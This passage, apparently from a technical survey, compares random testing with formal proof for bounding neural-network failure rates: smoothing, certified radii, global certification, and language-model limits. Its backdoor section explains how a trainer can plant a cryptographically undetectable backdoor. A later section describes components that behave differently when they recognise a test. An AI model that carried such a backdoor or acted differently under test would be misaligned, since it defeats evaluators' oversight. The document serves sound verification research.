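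M can be large even when each change is small. If a component has 100 independent inputs, and some values of each become up to 10% more likely, M can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If some violating inputs can occur in use but never occur in the tests, M has no limit and the bound gives no information about p′.

M also has no limit when the mean of a normal distribution shifts. If a sensor reading has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the tests but mean 1 in use, the ratio is e^(x − 1/2), which grows without limit as x increases. The shape of the two distributions still gives a bound. In the worst case all the failures lie at the upper end, and the failure rate rises from p to

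p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 1),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. A rate of 10⁻⁶ then becomes at most 9 × 10⁻⁵. If the mean shifts by two standard deviations, it becomes at most 0.3%.

A tester with data from both distributions could estimate r(x) and reweight the test results. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that the true ratio is usually unknown and that such corrections can be fragile even when the shift looks minor. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that using an estimated ratio biases the failure rate by at most the estimate's average absolute error. An average error of 0.01 therefore allows a bias of up to one percentage point, which is 10,000 times a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

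### Failure density and the nearest failure

An adversary who can find an input that causes a failure can use it every time, which makes the failure rate in use 100%. A more useful measure is then how much the adversary has to change an ordinary input to cause a failure. Wang and colleagues report that a German standard, DIN SPEC 92001-2, separates robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to unintended changes in the data.

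Among changes up to a given size, one network can fail on a smaller share than another and still have a failure closer to the original input. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers. As a numerical example, suppose that a photograph is a point in a plane and that changes have a length of at most 1. Network A is right up to a distance of 0.9 from the photograph and wrong everywhere beyond. Network B is wrong only inside a disc of radius 0.01 whose centre is 0.1 from the photograph. A fails on 19% of the possible changes and B on 0.01%, but the nearest failure is 0.9 away for A and 0.09 away for B. B is therefore the better choice if the disturbances are random. A is better against an attacker who can move the photograph by up to 0.5, because that attacker can reach B's failures but not A's.

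When a model takes many input values, failures can be rare and still very close. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier, whose errors all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If normal noise with standard deviation σ in every input value causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error is at a distance of −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), which is 0.23 for σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so this noise typically moves it by 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

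Lowering the error rate does little to move the nearest error farther away. At an error rate of one in a billion, the same formula gives a distance of 0.60, still nine times closer than a typical noisy image. Even if this classifier passed three billion noise tests without an error, an attacker would still need only a small change to cause one.

Ford and colleagues found that most of the images they tested roughly followed the same relationship, even though neural networks are not linear. In one example, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted an error of that kind at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack, which could aim for any wrong label, found an error at 0.024. The formula can therefore roughly estimate the distance to one kind of error, but it can't replace a search for the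 nearest error of any kind.

Webb and colleagues accept that their splitting method may not suit cases with "an explicit and effective adversary". In such cases, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

Baluta and colleagues found that the largest input change for which PROVERO still certifies a low failure density correlates strongly with the size of change that attacks need. That largest change helps to compare networks, but they warn that it is not the distance to the nearest failure.

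### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can give a guarantee against every small change if the developer deploys an averaged, or "smoothed", version of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard version of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. To classify an input x, the smoothed network adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input number, runs the original network on the noisy copies, and returns the most probable answer.

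An attacker can change x but has no control over the noise. Moving x by a distance d only moves the centre of the noise distribution by d, so the bound for a shifted normal distribution applies again. If the original network gives the top answer with probability p_A around x, then around the changed input it still does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

The top answer stays the same as long as this probability is above one half, which is true for every d below

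R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Every input within a distance R of x therefore gets the same answer from the smoothed network, even if the attacker knows all its weights. A sharper formula also uses the probability p_B of the second most likely answer:

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius follows from these two probabilities alone.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates a lower bound. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top answer and 100,000 fresh ones to bound its probability with 99.9% confidence. If all n fresh copies give that answer, the bound is δ^(1/n), the same as for a run of n tests with no failures.

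| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |

With σ = 0.5, 100,000 agreeing copies certify a radius of about 1.9 (3.81σ). If 1,000 of them give a different answer, the radius falls to about 1.15 (2.3σ).

These radii are straight-line distances, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1 lets an attacker change one colour value by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture equally can change each by about two thirds of a level. Rotating the picture or covering part of it usually produces a much larger change.

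At 99.9% confidence per picture, a tester who tries to certify 10,000 pictures may get up to ten wrong certificates on average. The theorem assumes exact probabilities, but the deployed system picks its most common answer on a limited number of noisy copies of the input and abstains if the result is too close. An attacker can therefore make it abstain by moving the input to a point where two answers are almost equally common.

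### What smoothing costs

More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed network that classified 67% correctly without an attack. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%.

Later versions use an image generator to remove the noise before the network classifies the picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested this approach in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* and also chose a separate noise level for each picture. The table compares results at a radius of 1, counting only certified pictures that are also classified correctly.

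| Method on ImageNet | Kind of guarantee | Accuracy without attack | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 99.9% confidence | 57% | 37% |
| Noise removal, σ = 0.5 | 99.9% confidence | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Sun and colleagues, separate noise levels | 99.9% confidence | 74.0% | 48.0% |
| LipNeXt | Proof | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Separate noise levels did better than the previous method of that kind, which certified 41.0%, but worse at this radius than a fixed σ of 0.5. At a radius of 2, they certified 17% and the fixed level certified none, because even when all 10,000 copies agree, the largest radius they can certify is 3.2σ, or 1.6.

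The last row comes from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which describes a network of two billion parameters whose output can never change by more than its input does. Because of this limit, one run of the network is enough for a proof if the scores of the top two answers are far enough apart. The proof needs no case splits, even though the network has about 14 times as many parameters as VGG16, the largest image network in the verification competition. The previous best method of this kind certified 14.2% of pictures. Smoothing still certifies more than twice as many pictures as LipNeXt, but it has a small chance of error and needs thousands of runs per picture.

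Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of pictures. Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds to certify a small CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 copies and standard smoothing, and about 23 seconds with their own method.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, point out that useful radii also usually require training the network on noisy inputs. Their method avoids this training and most of the runs, and was up to 494 times faster on small devices. It gains this speed by treating most of the network as linear near the input and sampling from an approximate distribution of answers. More samples reduce the sampling error but not the approximation error, so the certificate's reliability depends on how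 accurate the approximation is.

Researchers have begun to apply smoothing to models that write text. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, sort each response into a class, such as harmful or harmless, so that they can again take a vote across the noisy copies. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that certification is most natural for single components that process images and remains difficult for whole systems.

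### Backdoors that testing cannot find

An adversary may also have trained the network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for loan decisions. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

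The construction uses digital signatures, which are strings of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the public key can check. The company's network treats part of each application as a message and the remaining digits as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original network.

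Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure and that no efficient black-box test can detect it. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Much of cryptography relies on this assumption, but nobody has proved it. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most as a power of the problem's size, and black-box if the tester can choose inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the network. The tester also lacks the secret key.

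A statistical bound on a network with such a backdoor can be true even though every application has a slightly altered version that the network approves. Suppose that one in 2¹²⁸ of the possible digit strings is a valid signature and that ordinary applications contain random digits. The backdoor then opens by chance on about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of applications, far below any tolerance anyone could test. Choosing tests cleverly doesn't help either, because finding a backdoored input would mean forging a signature.

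A tester who can inspect this network may notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built other backdoors for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. These backdoors stay undetectable even when the tester sees all the weights and the training data. To plant one, the company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used in it. These results depend on further assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, and they don't cover deep networks trained in the usual way.

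A sound verifier would never certify a backdoored network as locally robust, because the network isn't. Certifying honestly trained networks of these two kinds would therefore distinguish them from backdoored ones. The theorem rules out any fast way to do this, so a fast, sound verifier must also fail to prove robustness for almost all the honest networks.

Smoothing can disable a backdoor without finding it if the noise is much larger than the input change that triggers it. A company that knows the noise level can design its backdoor to need a larger change. Adding enough noise to block that backdoor may make the network useless. The bank could instead supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the company trained the network as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this works when the company provides only computing power, but is much harder when the bank also relies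 on the company's expertise.

### Components that recognise a test

A network can have the same weights in tests and in use and still behave differently if its inputs reveal whether it is being tested. The clue might be the wording of a question, an unrealistic simulated road or a date that never changes. It doesn't matter for the sampling calculation whether someone intended the difference or the network learned it by accident.

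Suppose a component fails only on inputs that look like real use. If every test is recognizable as a test, none of them can reveal a failure, and M has no limit. If 1% of the tests look like real use and otherwise match it, M is 100. Three million tests without a failure, which would normally certify a failure rate below 10⁻⁶, then support a bound of only 10⁻⁴.

Srivastava analyses a more general case, in which a trigger that changes the behaviour appears in a share t of the tests and a larger share u of real inputs. Let L be the difference in failure rate between inputs with and without the trigger. For any method of estimating the failure rate in use from n random tests, there is a component for which the average error is at least

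(uL/4)·(1 − t)ⁿ.

With t = 10⁻⁶, u = 0.5 and L = 1, an estimate from 3,000 tests can be wrong by more than 12 percentage points on average. The tests almost never include the trigger, so they can't distinguish a safe component from one that always fails on the trigger. It takes about three million tests to have a 95% chance of including it.

A tester who can detect the trigger's effect inside the network avoids part of this problem but needs samples from real use. Even with a perfect detector, the sample size Srivastava proves sufficient is about a million for an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence. A tester can also draw tests at random from real use and check the answers afterwards. The component then has no way to detect a test, but any failures will already have happened unless someone checks each answer before it takes effect.

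### What a local proof covers

A proof holds for every input in the set X it covers, even one chosen by an attacker who knows all the network's weights. If a share q of the inputs in use falls outside X, the failure rate in use is at most q, because failures can occur only outside X.

The proof gives no information about inputs outside X, and ordinary noise can push an input outside it. In the panda example, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 and typically moved the picture by a distance of about 31, while the certificates in the table above cover distances only up to 1. Such a certificate covers even the worst change within that distance but almost none of the noisy copies, so random tests are a better way to find out how the network handles those copies.

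A proof also covers only the numbers that reach the network. The proved 1,500-point limit for ACAS Xu holds for every distant, slow intruder in the specified range, even one whose pilot is trying to cause a collision. If someone falsifies the sensor readings, the limit still holds for the false numbers, but the real intruder may be much closer.

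## Can sampling and proof be combined?

Researchers already combine the two methods when they prove local robustness at a few hundred test images and report the share of images for which a proof succeeded. Each proof covers every permitted change to one image, but the share is an estimate because the images are a sample. If a verifier proves robustness for 180 of 300 images, the share is 60%, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for images in general runs from about 54% to 66%. If all 300 proofs succeed, up to 1% of images may still lack robustness. Timeouts add uncertainty that more images cannot remove, since nobody knows how many of the undecided images are robust.

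In *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured how much average results vary with the choice of images. For a three-layer digit-recognition network, they computed the largest change per pixel that a verifier could prove harmless, averaged it over 10 random images, and repeated this 100 times. The averages had a standard deviation of about 6%, which fell to 2% when each average used 100 images. If two networks differ by a few per cent on ten images each, the difference may come entirely from the choice of images.

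### From local checks to a global guarantee

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, derive a guarantee for a network's whole input distribution from local checks. They require robustness only at inputs where the network gives its answer a fairly high confidence score c(x), which lies between 0 and 1. If they required it at every input, only a network that always gives the same answer would pass, because an input right next to the boundary between two answers is never robust.

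Let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different answer. The method draws s inputs from D, computes c(x) for each, and uses a local robustness procedure to find r(x). For any score κ, let ρ(κ) be the smallest distance among the sampled inputs that score κ or more. The theorem is that, with confidence 1 − δ,

P(r(x) < ρ(κ), given c(x) ≥ κ) < ε/q

for all values of κ at once, provided that the sample shows at least a share q of inputs to score that high. Here ε sets the precision and determines the sample size.

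The proof reduces each input to two numbers, its score and its distance. The inputs that would break the guarantee for a given κ and ρ have scores of at least κ and distances below ρ, so they occupy a corner region of a plane. A large enough random sample is an ε-net, meaning that it includes at least one input from every such region with a probability of ε or more. If a region contains no sampled input, its probability is therefore below ε, and dividing ε by q gives the bound for inputs with high scores.

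The sample size depends on how complicated the regions are, and corner regions of a plane are equally simple whether the original inputs had five numbers or 150,528. Apart from a negligible term, the requirement is

s ≥ (2/(ε·ln 2)) · (ln(2/δ) + 2·ln(2s)).

With ε = 0.0001, q = 0.01 and 99% confidence, this gives 989,534 inputs and certifies a rate of 1%. With ε = 0.0025 and q = 0.05, it gives 31,635 inputs and certifies 5%. A tester who fixed κ and ρ beforehand could certify 1% with only 459 inputs scoring above κ, if all of them were robust. Finding that many would take about 46,000 draws if one input in a hundred scores above κ. To be free to choose κ and ρ after seeing the results, the tester therefore needs about 20 times as many draws.

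Blohm and colleagues ran the method 230 times on 40 image networks with 39,000 to 9.5 million parameters. They then checked the guarantee from each run against 10,000 test images, and 211 of the guarantees were consistent with the test results. Some of the other 19 may be chance results, because only about a hundred test images remain at the highest scores, so two violations are enough to exceed 1%.

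In 80 of the runs, the local procedure was an incomplete verifier, which gives a proved lower bound on r(x). The guarantee is then a statistical bound on the share of inputs for which the property is not proved. Of these 80 runs, 78 were consistent. The other 150 runs used the attack PGD, which may miss the closest violating input, so their statistical guarantee only bounds how often this attack succeeds within the distance ρ(κ). All the runs on the network with 9.5 million parameters used PGD. According to the paper, exact methods for the same global property handle networks with only a few hundred parameters.

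The theorem also requires independent inputs from the right distribution. The two datasets contain 60,000 and 70,000 images, so the researchers produced their samples by adding noise to validation images. They give a version of the theorem for this case, in which the bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(q − Λ) if no event's probability differs by more than Λ between the sampled distribution and the real one. With the stricter settings, a Λ of 0.001 raises the certified rate from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 leaves no guarantee.

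### Adding up the proved parts

A verifier can also bound the failure rate without sampling. The program by Boetius and colleagues starts with a box containing all permitted inputs and computes bounds on the network's output over it. If the bounds show that every input in the box satisfies the property, or that every input violates it, the program doesn't divide the box further. Otherwise, it splits the box in two along one input variable and computes bounds for each half, taking the most probable boxes first. At any point, the failure rate is at least the total probability of the boxes the program has proved unsafe, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those it has proved safe.

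A small example is the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1, and the square of inputs is divided into 16 equal squares. Exact bounds on y in each square show that 10 squares are safe, 4 are unsafe except on edges of probability zero, and 2 contain both safe and unsafe inputs. The failure rate is therefore between 25% (4/16) and 37.5% (6/16). The exact value is 31.25%.

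Halving the sides of the squares halves this gap and doubles the number of undecided squares, which lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With d inputs, that boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so halving the gap multiplies the number of undecided boxes by roughly 2^(d − 1), which is 16 for five inputs and 128 for eight.

The table shows how the proved range narrows for three ACAS Xu networks and the property φ2. The exact rates come from another program, which ran on more powerful hardware.

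| Network | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | Proved range after 10 seconds | Proved range after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% |

These ranges are proved, while plain sampling gets an estimate of similar precision in far less time but with a small chance of error.

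The method can also compare probabilities. One test used networks that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The program checked whether the rates of positive predictions for women and men were close enough to count as fair. It took less than half an hour for networks with up to seven inputs but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. With four inputs, checking networks of up to 10,000 units took hardly longer than checking small ones, although the larger networks were no more accurate and may have learned equally simple rules.

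The distribution D must have a formula that gives the exact probability of any box. Normal distributions and many models of tabular data meet this condition, but nobody has such a formula for street scenes. The calculation also ignores rounding errors in the probabilities, though Boetius and colleagues say it could account for them.

### Why measuring is harder than finding

One violating input is enough to disprove a property, but an exact failure rate has to account for all of them. Similarly, in the logic puzzles described earlier, one satisfying assignment proves that a puzzle has a solution, but a count of the solutions has to cover all 2ᵛ assignments of its v variables. The class of such counting problems is called #P, and a problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Counting the solutions is #P-hard even when every clause has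 only two variables, although a fast algorithm can find a single solution in that case.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* proved that computing the exact share of violating inputs is #P-hard for neural networks. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues showed that no fast deterministic method can guarantee even an answer within a constant factor, unless P = NP. Random testing avoids this difficulty by estimating the failure rate to within an absolute error instead. It can quickly give a rate to within one percentage point, but it can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻³⁰ from zero.

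A list of the safe regions would be more useful than a single rate, since a developer could retrain the network on the other regions or forbid its use there. Computing the list exactly is at least as hard as computing the rate exactly. Marzari and colleagues approximate the list with the tool ε-ProVe, which splits boxes like the method of Boetius and colleagues but tests random inputs from each box instead of computing bounds for it. The tool draws 3,500 inputs per box. If all of them satisfy the property, it lists the box as safe, and if all of them violate it, it lists the box as unsafe. If the results are mixed, it splits the box unless the sides have reached a minimum length.

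No test in any listed box found a violation, so the usual formula applies, with δ divided among the boxes. For a single box, 1,379 tests without a violation give 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of the box is unsafe. About 3,250 such tests per box are enough to give the same confidence that this bound holds for 10,000 boxes at once. The guarantee is statistical, so a "safe" box may still contain violations.

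On a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe listed 43.69% of the inputs as safe in 0.3 seconds. An exact count gave 44.46% and took over three hours. On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe listed 2,462 boxes that cover 97.47% of the inputs, while a million plain tests gave an estimated safe share of 99.25%. Up to 0.5% of the inputs within the boxes may be violations, so the list shows only that the failure rate is at most 3.0%, about four times the plain estimate of 0.75%. ε-ProVe is therefore a poor way to estimate a rate, but it has the advantage of showing where the safe inputs are.

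The theorem also guarantees that the list covers a minimum share of the safe inputs, but this minimum shrinks quickly as the number of input variables, d, grows. If boxes with sides at least ten times the minimum length can fill the safe region, the list covers at least 0.8ᵈ of it. That is 64% for two variables and 0.7% for the 22 variables of the robot controllers in the experiments. In practice, the tool's list covered much more than the minimum. For one controller, it covered 64.7% of all inputs, and plain sampling estimated that 67.6% were safe.

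A verifier can prove that individual boxes are safe. In two cases where ε-ProVe listed the whole input set as safe, the researchers confirmed this with a standard verifier.

### Proofs for random noise

A verifier that checks local robustness has to allow for the most harmful combination of changes, even if random noise almost never produces it. PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues, keeps the verifier's bounds but applies them to random noise. The verifier supplies a linear function that never exceeds the network's margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Let μ be the value of this function at the original image, let aᵢ be its coefficients, and let e be the largest change to any pixel. In the worst case, the function falls to

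μ − e · (sum of |aᵢ|).

If the changes are independent and equally likely to go up or down, many of them cancel out. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

P(the function falls to zero or below) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2e² · (sum of aᵢ²))).

For an image of 784 pixels with equal coefficients a, the worst-case proof needs a margin μ above 784·e·a. A failure rate of at most 10⁻⁴ needs a margin of only about 120·e·a, and a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ needs about 180·e·a. Lowering the tolerated failure rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore requires a margin only one and a half times as large, while plain testing would need 100,000 times as many tests.

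The actual gains are smaller because the linear function becomes less accurate as e grows. The table compares the largest change per pixel for four networks, averaged over ten images.

| Network | Proved for every change | Failure rate of at most 10⁻⁴ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 units | 0.0275 | 0.0491 | 79% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 34% |
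| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 11% |

Weng and colleagues describe these results as having 99.99% confidence, but the 0.01% is a failure rate under random noise. They prove the bound on this rate without sampling, so it has no δ. The bound assumes that the noise changes each pixel independently. It therefore gives no protection against an attacker, who would choose changes that don't cancel out, and it doesn't cover glare or blur, which affect neighbouring pixels together.

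A variant for normally distributed noise is only approximate, because the linear function is valid only while every pixel stays within e of its original value. The researchers chose noise that keeps a single pixel in that range 99.7% of the time. If the noise is independent across pixels, all 784 stay in range together only about 12% of the time.

### Estimating the ranges inside a network

The sloping lines that a verifier uses for unstable ReLUs depend on the range of each ReLU's input. Proved ranges tend to be too wide, especially in deep layers. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which estimates the ranges by sampling instead. It runs the network on random inputs from the permitted region and records the lowest and highest value at each unit. It then widens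 these ranges slightly and passes them to an ordinary verifier.

In one worked example, a network with two inputs has outputs between −33.0 and 18.9. CROWN, a standard verifier, calculates bounds of −42 and 24.3. Using sampled ranges raises the lower bound to −34.9 and leaves the upper bound unchanged.

On larger networks, PT-LiRPA accepted per-pixel changes 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as those CROWN could prove harmless. The largest gain was on a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, where the limit rose from 0.0024 to 0.0087. The advantage shrank when the underlying verifier already had tight ranges. PT-LiRPA accepted larger changes than randomised smoothing on most of the seven networks, but smaller ones on one. All these figures are averages over ten images.

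One of the method's two guarantees is that, with a chosen confidence, the computed bounds hold for all but a small share of the permitted inputs. This statistical claim is valid, but if the aim is only to show that failures are rare, a run of ordinary tests with no failures does so more directly.

The stronger guarantee covers every permitted input, as a proof does. It relies on extreme value theory, which estimates how far the true maximum lies beyond the highest values in a sample. This is difficult when inputs have many dimensions. For example, if a unit adds up 784 pixel changes, each between −1 and 1, its true maximum is 784, but the highest of 350,000 random draws is only about 75 because most of the changes cancel out. The correction added to the sample maximum would have to make up the difference, and in the experiments the corrections averaged only 8% to 10%. The paper also proves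 a bound that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution near its maximum, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The paper's stated confidence of at least 99% is also doubtful. The corrections of 8% to 10% allow a 1% chance of error at each end of each unit's range, so the paper's formula for the whole network gives no guarantee when there are more than 1,000 units. To reduce the total chance of error to 1%, each correction would have to be at least 2,000 times larger. A check on one image against the exact range of all ten outputs found the computed bounds correct. That is encouraging, but the larger accepted changes are heuristic results, and an attacker might still find a violation within them.

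### Estimates from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, wants to calculate the probability of a rare failure from a network's internal structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this work as it stood at the end of 2025. ARC intends to use the method in training, where one program would search for the input distribution that makes a model cause catastrophes most often, while another would adjust the model to make them rarer. Both programs would need estimates of the failure rate, which soon becomes too low to estimate by sampling.

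Suppose that a detector classes an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the structure of the model shows them to be independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ tests to see all three conditions occur together once. ARC estimates that finding the probability of each condition separately would take about three million tests, but the result would be rough because each condition would occur only about once per million tests. Estimating the product of the three probabilities to within 10% takes about 300 million tests, and the same tests can be used for all three conditions.

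The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single unusual kind of input, with a probability of 10⁻⁹, makes all three true at once, the real rate is at least a billion times higher than the estimate. Even 300 million tests would probably not include such an input. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to multiplying the failure rates of independently written programs. ARC answers that the independence should come from an analysis of the network, which would also reveal a common cause.

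ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network's own list of parameters, from which an algorithm can estimate the average output. The algorithm must meet three conditions for any number n:

- It takes no longer than about n runs of the network.
- Its typical error is no larger than that of an average over n random runs.
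- It is "mechanistic", which means that it derives the estimate from the network's structure and does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. An explanation of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm counts only the 100 known cases and estimates 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, unless the explanation gives a reason why the other inputs should behave the same way.

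To prevent the explanation from just containing the answer, ARC requires the algorithm to answer questions about the network chosen at random from a set too large for the explanation to list. People do not have to be able to understand the explanation. In the version that matters in practice, a program builds the explanation while the network trains and takes about as long as the training.

The principle requires only the accuracy of sampling because some networks contain parts with no structure to exploit. If the output depends on 1,024 effectively random values and there is time to check 512, no method can do much better than sampling. ARC expects an algorithm that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but this is a hope and doesn't follow from the principle.

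By the end of 2025, ARC had an algorithm that matched sampling on a simpler problem, estimating the probability that a random point lies on the correct side of every plane in a randomly chosen set. It also had an algorithm for networks with random weights and very wide layers, which matched sampling in experiments, and had sketched a proof. This second algorithm passes averages, variances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer and drops the most complicated ones.

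The method breaks down on trained networks, because the correlations it drops may then be the largest. ARC had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. It had no solution for deeper trained networks or for recurrent networks, which use the same weights repeatedly and can therefore develop more intricate structure. It also thought the algorithm for trained networks might be slower than sampling in practice.

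Even a full solution would not produce a certificate in the sense of the earlier sections. The error bound is an average over random questions or training runs, so it doesn't limit the error for a particular failure in a particular network. Structural estimates for trained networks are therefore heuristic at present. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton have tested some on very small language models, where they could check the estimates against extensive sampling.

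## What failure rates can be shown for large language models?

Exhaustive proof is not yet feasible for deployed language models, so any guarantee about how often they fail has to come from random testing. If n random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Researchers have tried to estimate the rates of failures as rare as one in a billion with other methods, but those estimates carry no guarantee.

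### How far proof has come

In the 2025 verification competition, even the best tool failed to decide many problems on vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about eight billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many.

Size is only part of the difficulty. The central operation of a transformer is attention, which lets the network combine information from different places in a text. The network computes a score sᵢ for each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and averages a set of values vᵢ, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores:

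(sum of vᵢ · e^(sᵢ)) / (sum of e^(sᵢ)).

Each score is a sum of products in which both factors depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) names these products and the exponential weights, known as softmax, as the main reasons transformers are harder to verify than older networks.

Verifiers are getting better at bounding the weighted average that attention computes. Suppose the values are 3, 1 and 0, and each score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately finds that any of them can reach 79%. It then lets the first two weights both be 79% and concludes that the average is at most 3.15, which is higher than any of the three values. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, proved that the average is always highest when the largest values get their highest possible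 scores and the rest get their lowest. The verifier only has to find how many values should get their highest scores. Here the best choice is to raise the first score alone, which gives 2.47. With 1,000 tokens, there are about 1,000 options to check, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of highest and lowest scores.

They also proved that no tighter bound follows from the score ranges alone, so a tighter one would require information about how the scores depend on each other and on the values. Their experiments used attention networks that classify small images from the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets.

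The number of possible inputs is a further obstacle for text. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every sequence in the worst case. A practical proof therefore needs a set of inputs whose structure it can use, such as all texts that fit a given pattern.

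They propose translating the model into a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine that reads text one symbol at a time and for which verification methods already exist. So far they can translate only a single-layer transformer, and the automaton only approximates it. The procedure also needs the network's output for every pair of sequences up to a chosen length, which is about 6 × 10¹⁸ pairs for GPT-2 Small's vocabulary and a length of two tokens.

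Limiting how far the output can change when the input changes, as LipNeXt does for images, also helps little with language models. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the limits become too loose over many layers, and that enforcing them would keep attention from concentrating on the few words that matter.

Even unlimited computing power could not prove that a language model never gives a harmful answer, because that claim is generally false. A language model usually draws each token at random, and softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Every possible answer, including every harmful one, therefore has some chance of appearing, unless the software cuts off the least probable tokens or filters the result. A useful proof would have to bound the probability of harmful answers, which would first require a mathematical definition of "harmful".

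### Two sources of chance

Whether a query leads to a harmful answer depends on which prompt arrives and on which answer the model draws for it. Let D(x) be the probability of prompt x, and r(x) the probability that the model's answer to x is harmful. The failure rate per query is

p = sum of D(x) · r(x) over all prompts x.

Models with the same failure rate p can differ greatly in how easily an attacker can exploit them. Suppose one model always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million and never to the others, while another gives a harmful answer to every prompt with probability one in a million. Both have a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ in ordinary use. But anyone who finds a bad prompt for the first model can get a harmful answer every time, while an attacker would need a million attempts on average with the second, whatever the prompt.

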